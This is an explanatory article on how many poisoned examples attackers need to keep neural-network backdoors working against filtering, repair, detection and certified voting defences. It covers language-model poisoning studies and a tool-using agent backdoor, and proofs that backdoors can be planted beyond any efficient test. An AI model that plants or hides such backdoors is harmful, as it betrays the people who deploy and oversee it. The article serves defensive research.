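# What it costs attackers to keep neural network backdoors working under defences

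## Backdoors, defences and the ways attackers' costs are counted

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern in a picture, a phrase in a text, or a condition such as the date. On every other input the model behaves normally, so users have little reason to suspect it. The first attacks of this kind date from 2017 and the first defences from 2018. Research on defences has grown quickly since then. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, covers 183 papers.

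A defence might stop an attack altogether, or it might leave the attack possible but force the attacker to use more poisoned data, use more computing or run a greater risk of getting caught. Measuring these added costs takes some care, because attackers face several of them at once and different studies count different ones.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a network to read handwritten digits, using thousands of labelled images. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output) until its answers match the labels. An attacker creates poisoned examples by copying some of the images, adding the same small mark to each copy and changing the labels, so that a marked 1 is labelled "5". The mark is the only difference between a 1 labelled "1" and its copy labelled "5", so the network learns to use the mark to tell them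 apart. Unmarked images keep their true labels, and the network still reads them correctly.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs (here, images with the attacker's mark) on which the model does what the attacker wants, was above 99.9%. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, was at most 0.17 percentage points lower than an honestly trained network's. A customer who tests the model on held-out images will not find the backdoor, since none of those images has the mark. The method also worked on a less artificial task than digit recognition. A backdoored street-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

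The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model for the customer. This training-control attacker can add poisoned examples, change the training settings or write the weights directly, as long as the finished model passes the customer's accuracy test. A data-only attacker can only slip examples into someone else's training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied a data-only attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 planted a backdoor with an ASR above 90% in a face-recognition system.

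Poisoning many examples is much harder for a data-only attacker than for a malicious builder. A data-only attacker has to keep the model's builder from noticing, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the reason most experiments poison 5% of the data or less. A malicious builder has no such limit and could poison the entire dataset. That attacker's main difficulty is getting anyone to adopt the model.

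### Where a defender can act

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) follows an image classifier from data collection to deployment, with several points where a defender can intervene.

- Filtering the data: the defender looks for poisoned examples before training and deletes them, for instance by checking whether some images in a class form a tight cluster of their own in a network's internal representation.
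- Robust training: the defender changes the training procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold, for instance by isolating the examples that the network fits suspiciously early and then training it to forget them.
- Detection: given a finished model, the defender tries to tell whether it has a backdoor, often by searching for a small pattern that pushes every image into the same class.
- Repair: the defender changes the model's weights to remove the backdoor, either by training a little further on a small set of trusted data or by deleting the neurons that seem to serve the trigger.
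- Checks at run time: the defender inspects inputs or outputs while the model is in use and rejects or cleans the suspicious ones.

Someone who downloads a finished model never sees the training data, so they cannot use filtering or robust training, the defences to which an attacker who can only poison data is most exposed. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, also separates attacks that poison the data from attacks that control the training. It helps to know which kind an experiment used before interpreting its result.

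### What attackers pay in

The most obvious measure of an attacker's effort is the poison count, the number of poisoned examples. Dividing it by the size of the training set gives the poisoning rate.

Access is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues argue that getting hold of an industrial training set or model can be very costly, but that an attacker could insert a few dozen images by compromising one member of a data-collection team. On this view, a low poison count is valuable mainly because the attacker then needs less access.

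The computing an attack needs ranges from almost none to a fair amount. Adding a mark to an image is trivial, but some clean-label attacks, which leave the labels of the poisoned examples correct, must optimise every poisoned image so that it looks natural and still misleads the network. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) covers clean-label poisoning in general, not only backdoors. In its experiments, crafting one set of poisoned images took about an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), and training a model on it took another 30 minutes. An attacker who needs one set would therefore use far less computing than the researchers, who ran 3,500 such attacks to get stable averages.

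Money could in principle serve as the common unit, since computing, data and access all have prices, although there is no price list for access. For computing, Gu and colleagues recorded a peak price in 2017 of $144 an hour for a rented machine with 16 GPUs, or $9 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the hour of crafting would cost $9 if it used one GPU.

Detectability, meaning how well a defender can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, also counts against an attack. Researchers often report it as a ROC AUC, the probability that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A larger or more aggressive attack may work better but still be a worse choice for the attacker if it raises the AUC.

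Finally, an attacker may accept a lower success rate, such as an ASR of 60% where 99% was possible, in return for fewer poisoned examples or a fainter trigger. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that every attack they tested became less effective when they allowed only smaller changes to each poisoned image. Whether the loss matters depends on the use, since an intruder who can try a door camera ten times needs less reliability than one who gets a single attempt.

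An attacker who controls training can strengthen a backdoor by giving up some of the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored detector of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, which weakened the backdoor. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, a gap of about 13 points. Strengthening the backdoor's neurons before retraining widened the gap to about 23 points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images to 68.3%, which might have led a customer with a strict accuracy test to reject the model.

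### Why count and rate give different pictures

The number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate are interchangeable measures only while the training set stays the same size. As the set grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a smaller fraction of it, and training sets for language models have grown enormously.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attacker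 therefore needed to poison a share of the training data more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the same number of documents.

The choice of unit also changes how practical an attack looks. Souly and colleagues conclude that bigger models are less safe, since a larger dataset offers more places to hide the same 250 documents. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which makes bigger models look safer because the number of poisoned documents grows with the dataset. At the average length of the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that share comes to roughly 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

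Reporting poisoning as a percentage had already caused problems in work on image classifiers. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images also varied. Attack success followed no consistent trend, and which attack looked stronger could depend on dataset size. Results from two papers that both use a 1% poisoning rate may therefore not be comparable.

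The poisoning rate still matters, though. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model that acts through software tools, meaning they trained an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. The count therefore decided whether the attack worked here too, but the proportion affected whether it stayed hidden. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor set it off on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. Where they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 met that limit, and a backdoor that goes off without its trigger is easy to catch. Even an attacker who controls the whole dataset therefore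 can't poison all of it if the backdoor has to stay conditional on its trigger.

Poisoning rates can also have different denominators. Abad and colleagues use the usual definition, poisoned examples divided by all training examples. For clean-label attacks, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) divides only by the number of examples in the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. At a 10% rate defined this way, the two clean-label attacks in its experiments reached attack success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78%, so its main comparison uses 50%. In a dataset with ten equal classes, half of one class is 5% of the data. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, an attacker who poisons an entire class has poisoned only 1% of the data. A percentage is hard to interpret without the number of poisoned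 examples and the size of the dataset.

### Survival cost

The survival cost of a backdoor is the least an attacker must spend for ASR to stay above a chosen level after a given defence. Poison count is the easiest unit in which to write this down. Fix the dataset, the model and the type of attack, and choose a level of success a that the attacker would settle for, say 90%. Let m_D(a) be the smallest poison count that keeps ASR at or above a after defence D:

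m_D(a) = min { m : ASR after D, with m poisoned examples, is at least a }

Let m_0(a) be the same quantity without a defence. The ratio m_D(a) / m_0(a) is the factor by which the defence multiplies the amount of poisoned data the attacker needs, so a ratio of 1 means the defence doesn't change that amount.

Chance complicates this definition a little, because near the threshold, training runs on the same mixture of data can end with very different ASRs. In four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in random seed, the final training losses were almost identical, but the ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%. So ASR in the formula has to mean an average over runs, or the attacker has to specify how often the attack must succeed.

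An attacker who goes above m_D(a) is not necessarily safe, because adding more poison can make the backdoor easier to remove. Wu and colleagues tested defences that fine-tune the model on a small clean set, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate went up, the ASR left after the defence first rose and then fell sharply. In the one attack they examined closely, the model with 5% of its data poisoned already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the weights. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly and fine-tuning changed it more, which Wu and colleagues think is what broke the backdoor.

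Most papers do not measure m_D(a). They fix the poison count or rate, apply the defence and report the remaining ASR, which gives one point on the curve of ASR against poison count. If that ASR is at least a, m_D(a) is no higher than the count in the experiment. If it is below a, the attack failed at that count, but the reader cannot tell whether twice as many poisoned examples would have worked. Lukas and Kerschbaum come closer to the full curve by defining ASR, detectability and ASR after repair as functions of the number of poisoned examples.

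An example with invented numbers may make the difference clearer. An attacker wants an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% against a classifier with 50,000 training images, and needs 50 poisoned images to reach it when there is no defence. The defender will accept a loss of at most two percentage points of clean accuracy and runs a detector on the finished model.

| Defence (all figures invented) | ASR with 50 poisoned images | Smallest count for 90% ASR | Ratio to no defence | Detector's AUC at that count |
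|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Filter that deletes four in five poisoned images | 15% | 250 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Repair A | 10% | No count suffices | None | None |
| Repair B | 10% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.97 |

The three defences are not equally good, but a paper that tested each with 50 poisoned images would report an ASR of 10% or 15% every time, making them look about equal. The filter forces the attacker to submit five times as many poisoned images, 250 so that 50 get through, but the finished model looks no more suspicious than before. This is a modest obstacle if poisoned images are easy to supply.

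Under Repair A, the ASR climbs to 40% as the attacker adds poison and then declines. It never reaches 90%, so m_D(a) does not exist, and the attacker needs a different kind of attack or a lower target ASR. Under Repair B, the attacker can reach 90% with 2,000 poisoned images, but at that count the detector separates backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97. The defender can then discard the model, so surviving the repair is worth very little to the attacker. The detector can still be wrong about a single model, and the defender has to choose a threshold and accept some false alarms. With 40 times the data, the backdoor survives Repair B alone, but it probably does not survive when the detector is also running.

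### How much accuracy the defender may lose

The two-point limit in that example is necessary because, as Lukas and Kerschbaum point out, a defender can always remove a backdoor by resetting the model's weights, which also destroys everything else the model has learned. With no limit on lost accuracy, m_D(a) is infinite for every attack and the result is worthless. They stop any repair that lowers clean accuracy by more than two percentage points and call a model repaired when ASR is at most 5%. They also wrote that they knew of no other paper on backdoor defences that stated such a limit.

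Ranking defences by attack success rate (ASR) alone can favour one that ruins the model. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues, one defence cut average ASR to 0.1% or less at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, which would rank it first. But it left the model with a clean accuracy of about 3%, on a task where random guessing gets 1%. Several other defences in the same experiments kept clean accuracy above 60%.

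Combining ASR and clean accuracy into one score only partly helps. Wu and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rate that adds 1 to the drop in ASR, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy and halves the result. Suppose one defence cuts ASR from 100% to 50% without reducing clean accuracy, while another cuts ASR from 100% to 10% but lowers clean accuracy by 40 points. Both score 0.75, although the first leaves a usable model whose backdoor still works half the time and the second leaves a model that few people would want to use.

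A stated limit avoids this and makes survival costs comparable, because a defender who will give up more accuracy can repair more aggressively. If the defender in the invented example had been willing to lose five points of accuracy instead of two, Repair B could have run for longer, and 2,000 poisoned images might not have been enough.

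## What theory says about the least an attacker must spend

Even if an experiment shows that 50 poisoned images can get past a defence, a better attack might need fewer. Only a proof can establish the minimum an attacker needs across all attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A defence with such a proof is called a certified defence, and the amount of poisoning it provably withstands on a given input is that input's certificate.

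### Voting among models that share no data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) derives its lower bound on the attacker's effort from a vote among models. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, splits the training set into k parts. The defender trains a separate model on each part and assigns a new input to the class that gets the most votes from the k models.

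Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so inserting one poisoned example changes one part and leaves the other k − 1 unchanged. Levine and Feizi also fix the random seeds, so the models trained on the unchanged parts are identical. Inserting or deleting one example can therefore change at most one vote. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change up to two.

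Suppose the winning class has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. The worst a changed vote can do is move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore survives any r insertions or deletions up to

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker needs at least r + 1.

For example, say 50 models classify a photograph of a stop sign, and 31 vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for other signs. The gap between the top two is 19, so the certificate is 9. After nine switched votes "stop" still wins by 22 to 21, but a tenth could reverse the result. An attacker therefore needs at least ten poisoned images to change the answer, however they are made. The real number may be much higher, because the proof allows for the case where a single poisoned image can control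 a model's vote.

The defender wants a large k, because no certificate can exceed k/2, but more parts mean fewer training examples for each model. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three standard image datasets. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Average images per model | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
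|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST the trade is reasonable, since a model can learn something about digits from 20 images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers accuracy by almost 15 points. It also lowers the certificate, because weak models give different predictions and the gap in votes shrinks. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even in the best row the defender loses more than 20 points of accuracy, while Lukas and Kerschbaum allow a loss of two. In return, the defender gets protection against nine images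 in 50,000.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images, using labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version reached a median certificate of 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 at 89.02% accuracy. But it does not help against an attacker who puts triggers on the images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the original method by using each example in several models, which gives somewhat larger certificates against general poisoning.

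In all these medians, the attacker can choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. A backdoor attacker has to make one set work for every triggered input, so the number of poisoned examples needed may be higher. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes how many predictions a single poisoned set can change at once, for a related defence that trains its models on random samples.

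### When the input changes too

Levine and Feizi's proof assumes the attacker changes the training data but not the input. A backdoor attacker changes both. Suppose the 50 models from the example, all trained on clean data, classify a photograph of the stop sign with a sticker over part of the lettering, and the vote falls to 24 to 19. The certificate for this photograph is then 2, so three poisoned images might be enough to change the answer, while the clean photograph would need at least ten.

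*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting defences cover backdoors if the trigger alone can't fool models trained on unpoisoned data. But the defender doesn't know the trigger in advance. A defender who receives the stickered photograph can still count the votes on it. A wide gap in the votes means that clean training data would have led to the same answer on that photograph, but the answer could still be different without the sticker.

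*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) proves a backdoor certificate, which is stronger than a certificate for clean inputs. Let A(D, x) be the model's answer on input x after training on dataset D. A certificate for a clean input guarantees that A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most r examples. A backdoor certificate guarantees that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for the same datasets D′ and every version x′ of x that the attacker can make.

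BagFlip trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data with some pixel values changed at random. Each model classifies a randomly altered copy of the input, and the majority vote decides the label. Because of this randomness, clean and poisoned data often produce the same noisy samples. Zhang and colleagues use the size of that overlap to calculate the most an attacker could shift the vote.

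The noisiest version of BagFlip certified 91.9% of test images against poisoning of 3% of the training set when the task was to tell 0s from 1s and the attacker could change one pixel value per image but no labels. Even this result covers only a very restricted attacker, since a sticker on a stop sign changes far more than one pixel value. With two classes of CIFAR-10, the same version certified only 29.2% of test images at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, and its ordinary accuracy was 71.7%. On all ten classes, the certificates were close to zero. The defender also has to train 1,000 models, which took about 16 hours on one GPU for MNIST.

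### How the cost could grow with the dataset

Both defences are limited by how well a model can learn from a small sample. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that this limit applies to every possible defence. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learner can classify a given input reliably, and let N be the size of the training set. According to the conjecture, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by inserting and deleting N/n examples, up to a constant factor.

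If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, the tolerable poisoning rate is about 0.1% whatever the size of the training set, ignoring the constant. That allows about 50 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000 and about 5,000 in a set of 5 million.

Suppose the right answer for the input differs between two possible worlds, U and V. Suppose also that data from U and data from V can be matched up so that only a fraction d of the examples differ.

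A learner given far fewer than 1/d examples will probably get none that differ between the two worlds, so it can't tell them apart. This means n must be at least about 1/d. An attacker in world U can replace the roughly dN examples that differ, which makes the training set look exactly as if it came from V. If n is close to 1/d, the attacker has replaced about N/n examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove both halves of this argument. It settles the conjecture only for tasks that have a pair of worlds where d is close to 1/n, and it doesn't show that every task has such a pair.

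They prove the conjecture in three cases:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to find out the name of each group. With k groups, it needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker has to poison on the order of 1/k of the data.
- The labels of different inputs have nothing to do with each other, so the learner has to memorise each one. With m inputs, the two quantities are of order m and 1/m.
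- Each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points. The closer the input is to being equally far from two clouds, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer the attacker does.

None of these looks much like a deep network trained on photographs. The conjecture also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples, which most data-only attackers can't do. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) adds that the conjecture may overstate how much damage an attacker can do to many inputs at once, since each input may require a different poisoned set. A backdoor attacker faces a similar problem, although the shared trigger presumably makes it easier.

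If the conjecture is right, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn as efficiently as possible. Wang, Levine and Feizi tried to make the models learn more efficiently by training them on randomly altered copies of their images, a common way to get more out of little data. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the amount of poisoning that the vote provably withstood on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs.

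The conjectured minimum number of poisoned examples rises in proportion to the dataset, but it applies to attacks against the best possible defence. It therefore doesn't contradict the near-constant number found in language models, because those models had no defence.

For undefended training, Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a result that fits the language-model finding quite well. They consider a learner who picks any classifier that fits all the training data. If a backdoor is possible at all, then a poison count on the order of

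(V + log(1/q)) / ε

is sufficient. Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure, q is the accepted chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. Going from an ASR of 90% to 99% makes ε ten times smaller and the count in the formula ten times larger, but adding a million clean examples changes nothing.

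In the survival-cost notation, m_0(a) stays constant as the dataset grows, while the best defence might make m_D(a) grow in proportion to the dataset. If both results hold for real networks, which is far from certain, good defences become more valuable as training sets get larger.

The formula is no use for estimating how many poisoned examples an attack actually needs. The VC dimension of a deep network is typically at least as large as its number of weights. For a model with millions of weights, the formula therefore gives millions of poisoned examples, whereas the face-recognition attack of Chen, Liu and colleagues needed about 50.

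### Spare room in the model and the choice of trigger

Manoj and Blum also work out when a backdoor is possible. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If ordinary images always have black borders, the weights on the border pixels don't affect its answers on them. An attacker can use those weights to make a bright border pixel the trigger.

They call this freedom memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that the class of models can label in any way while still getting ordinary inputs right. If it is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no backdoor meets their definition of success, however many examples the attacker poisons. If it is one or more, a backdoor exists. A linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s when the data vary in only s of d directions, but its capacity can be zero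 when the data fill the whole space of allowed inputs. Deep networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, so in practice the theorem mostly explains why attacks on them work.

Manoj and Blum show that learning a backdoor-proof classifier from poisoned data is nearly the same problem as filtering enough of the poison out, because a method for one gives a method for the other, although not necessarily a fast one. So a defender can't expect robust training to succeed on data where filtering is impossible in principle. The proof assumes the defender knows the set of triggers the attacker might use, which is generous to the defender.

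*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies which triggers work best. In its model, the attacker adds a fixed shift, the trigger, to a fraction ρ of the training inputs and relabels them. The result depends on ρ, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data.

For a given overall error, a larger poisoned fraction ρ lowers the maximum error on triggered inputs. If 1% of the data carry the trigger and the model is wrong on 0.1% of the data overall, all of those errors could be on triggered inputs, so the model could be wrong on 10% of them. If 10% of the data carry the trigger, the same overall error means the model is wrong on at most 1% of triggered inputs. But the attacker can't raise ρ indefinitely, because errors on clean inputs become more likely.

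The best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest, because triggered inputs then land where there are few clean inputs with conflicting labels. For Gaussian data, the length of the trigger has to grow like the square root of ln N, where N is the number of examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million increases the required length by a factor of only about 1.4. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, as in the black border, an arbitrarily faint trigger in that direction works.

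Wang, Xian and colleagues also varied the brightness of a small patch on CIFAR-10 images, with 5% of the data poisoned. The model gave the attacker's answer on 51% of triggered images at a pixel value of 1 out of 255, and on 99% at a value of 30. An attacker can therefore make the trigger more visible instead of poisoning more data. They leave open how low ρ can go before every trigger fails, so their analysis doesn't give a minimum number of poisoned images.

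### A limit on the size of triggers

A larger trigger is also easier to catch. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this to build a certified filter for training data. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image a few times and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. Triggers are usually robust to noise, so the probabilities change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. The defender flags images whose probabilities are unusually stable, using a small set of trusted clean images to set the threshold.

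The theorem guarantees detection when the size of the trigger is at least

σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − c) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

where σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's class on the triggered image. The term c limits how far the noise moves the probabilities on that image, and b limits how often a noisy image without the trigger ends up in the attacker's class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.6 and invented values of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.30 for p, c and b, the limit is 0.6 × (0.81 + 0.52), or about 0.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 64 of them by 0.1 each makes a trigger of exactly that size.

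The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes that noise always makes the attacker's class less likely on a triggered image. The defender also can't observe c, so Lin and colleagues estimate it from the trusted clean images. A second theorem limits false alarms to about 6% with 100 trusted images and the paper's usual settings, but on CIFAR-10 the filter flagged between 5.9% and 29.6% of clean images. One possible reason is that the preliminary model was trained on the suspect images but not the trusted ones, so its predictions for the two groups respond differently to noise.

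Their test of an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, better shows how much data an attacker must poison. Triggers smaller than 0.8 had an attack success rate of only about 20% at the usual low poisoning rates. To keep the rate above 90% on CIFAR-10, the attacker had to poison 10% of the data. Even then, the filter caught 99.7% of the poisoned images when all classes were the same size. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, the filter caught only 46.5%, so about half of the poisoned images got through.

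### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these limits apply to attackers who tamper with data. An attacker who controls training can do much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how such an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, and prove it in two settings.

In one of them, the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. This works for any model, but the attacker has to be able to alter the finished model.

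In the other setting, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof here covers only certain learning algorithms, which first draw a large set of random features and then learn how to combine them. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so the poison count is zero. They control only the random numbers, and they choose numbers that look random but hide a backdoor. Every efficient detector has an AUC of practically 0.5. A customer who supplies the random numbers removes the access this attack needs.

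The proofs assume that certain computations are hard. The signature construction needs a scheme whose signatures nobody can forge efficiently. The version for random features assumes the hardness of a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

Breaking one signature scheme would not undo the signature result, because the attacker could switch to another. Cryptographers can build signatures from any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A faster way to break a scheme that still takes more than polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the key length) only forces the attacker to use longer keys. To undo the signature result altogether, someone would have to show that no such hard-to-reverse functions exist, which would also break most of modern cryptography.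 The random-features result is more vulnerable because it depends on a single problem being hard, and an efficient algorithm for that problem would undo the proof. If the signature scheme in a model that already contains a backdoor is broken, anyone who can read the model's public key and forge signatures could trigger the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes provably remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it and without access to the model's code or weights. The techniques draw on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that makes it possible to compute the value at a particular input from the values at random inputs.

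In a simple case, the true answers follow a linear rule in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose the suspect model is wrong on at most 1% of all possible inputs, including all the triggered ones. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a completely random input, so each has at most a 1% chance of hitting an error. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even if x contains the trigger. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes mistakes rarer.

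Hiding the backdoor better does not help an attacker against this defence. To defeat it, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on many more inputs, and an ordinary accuracy test would detect that.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues state that their results depend on the correct labels having the right kind of structure, which nature determines and the attacker can't change. Nobody knows a formula that recovers the label of a stop sign from the labels of two random-looking images. So the earlier impossibility result does not rule out defences in general, but this way around it isn't available yet for photographs and ordinary text.

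### Treating attack and defence as a game

The proofs above cover the worst case. In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) study what an attacker and a defender would do if each chose the best response to the other. The attacker mounts a clean-label attack and chooses the trigger's strength. The researchers simulate different combinations of choices to measure clean accuracy and ASR, combine these two measures into a single payoff, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

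They find that neither side always does best by using its full strength. A strong trigger causes more errors, but it also gives the defender more information. The small example below uses invented numbers, and the payoff is the ASR that remains after the defence.

| Attacker's choice | Light filtering | Heavy filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Strong trigger | 90% | 20% |
| Faint trigger | 60% | 50% |

The defender does better with heavy filtering whichever trigger the attacker uses. Knowing this, the attacker chooses the faint trigger and gets 50%.

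Suppose that the faint trigger needs many more poisoned images, and that the attacker counts the extra effort as a loss of 40 points of ASR. The faint trigger is then worth only 10 points against heavy filtering, so the attacker switches to the strong one and accepts 20%. The extra effort, which the table left out, changes the attacker's best strategy and cuts the damage by more than half.

Kallas and colleagues measure clean accuracy and ASR in their simulations, but the weight given to each is a modelling choice. Their payoff combines only these two measures, so it doesn't separately count poisoned data, computing or access. They also treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, which makes it much easier to solve. That assumption doesn't quite hold for backdoors, because the defender has to use the model and the attacker needs someone to deploy it, so both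 want it to work well on clean inputs. The equilibria are useful for seeing the direction of each side's incentives, but they can't be used to work out an attacker's budget.

### Where the proofs run out

Defenders get the strongest guarantee when they have all the training data, enough compute to train dozens or thousands of models, and a task with only a few classes. They can then calculate a number of poisoned examples that is certain not to change the answer for a given input. Extending the guarantee to the same input with the trigger added requires a method like BagFlip, which so far works only on very easy tasks with very small triggers.

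Most people who use neural networks can't defend themselves by training many models on separate slices of the data and taking a majority vote. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to split. A company that trains a large language model can't realistically train a thousand of them on separate slices of the text. Majority voting also needs a small set of classes to vote on, which a model that generates free text doesn't have.

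Further training is one of the most common defences, but no general theorem covers it either. None of these results gives a number of poisoned examples below which a backdoor must disappear when a defender fine-tunes an ordinary deep network on clean data, or above which it must survive. The only evidence on this comes from experiments, which can't rule out a better attack later.

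## Experiments that vary the number of poisoned examples

Researchers can measure how much poison a backdoor needs in cases the theorems don't cover. They usually run a sweep, in which they change only the poison count and keep the dataset, model, trigger and defence the same. A sweep traces part of the curve of ASR against poison count that defines survival cost.

Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poisoned examples and tested both repair and detection. They argue that more poisoned examples make a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. If that is right, studies that test only one kind of defence make attackers look stronger than they are.

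### Two games between attacker and defender

Lukas and Kerschbaum define each property as a game. In the robustness game, the defender collects n clean images and m poisoned ones, can filter them, and trains a model. The defender then repairs the model with r trusted images and deploys it. The defence's score is the model's expected clean accuracy minus its expected attack success rate (ASR), although the experiments apply the two-point limit on lost accuracy instead.

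In the detectability game, the defender trains one model on n clean and m poisoned images and another on n + m clean images. The detector gets one of the two models, chosen by a coin toss, and r trusted images, but none of the training data. It has to work out whether the model has a backdoor.

The rules allow filtering, but the experiments test only what happens after training, so the results apply to attackers whose poisoned examples have already got past any filter.

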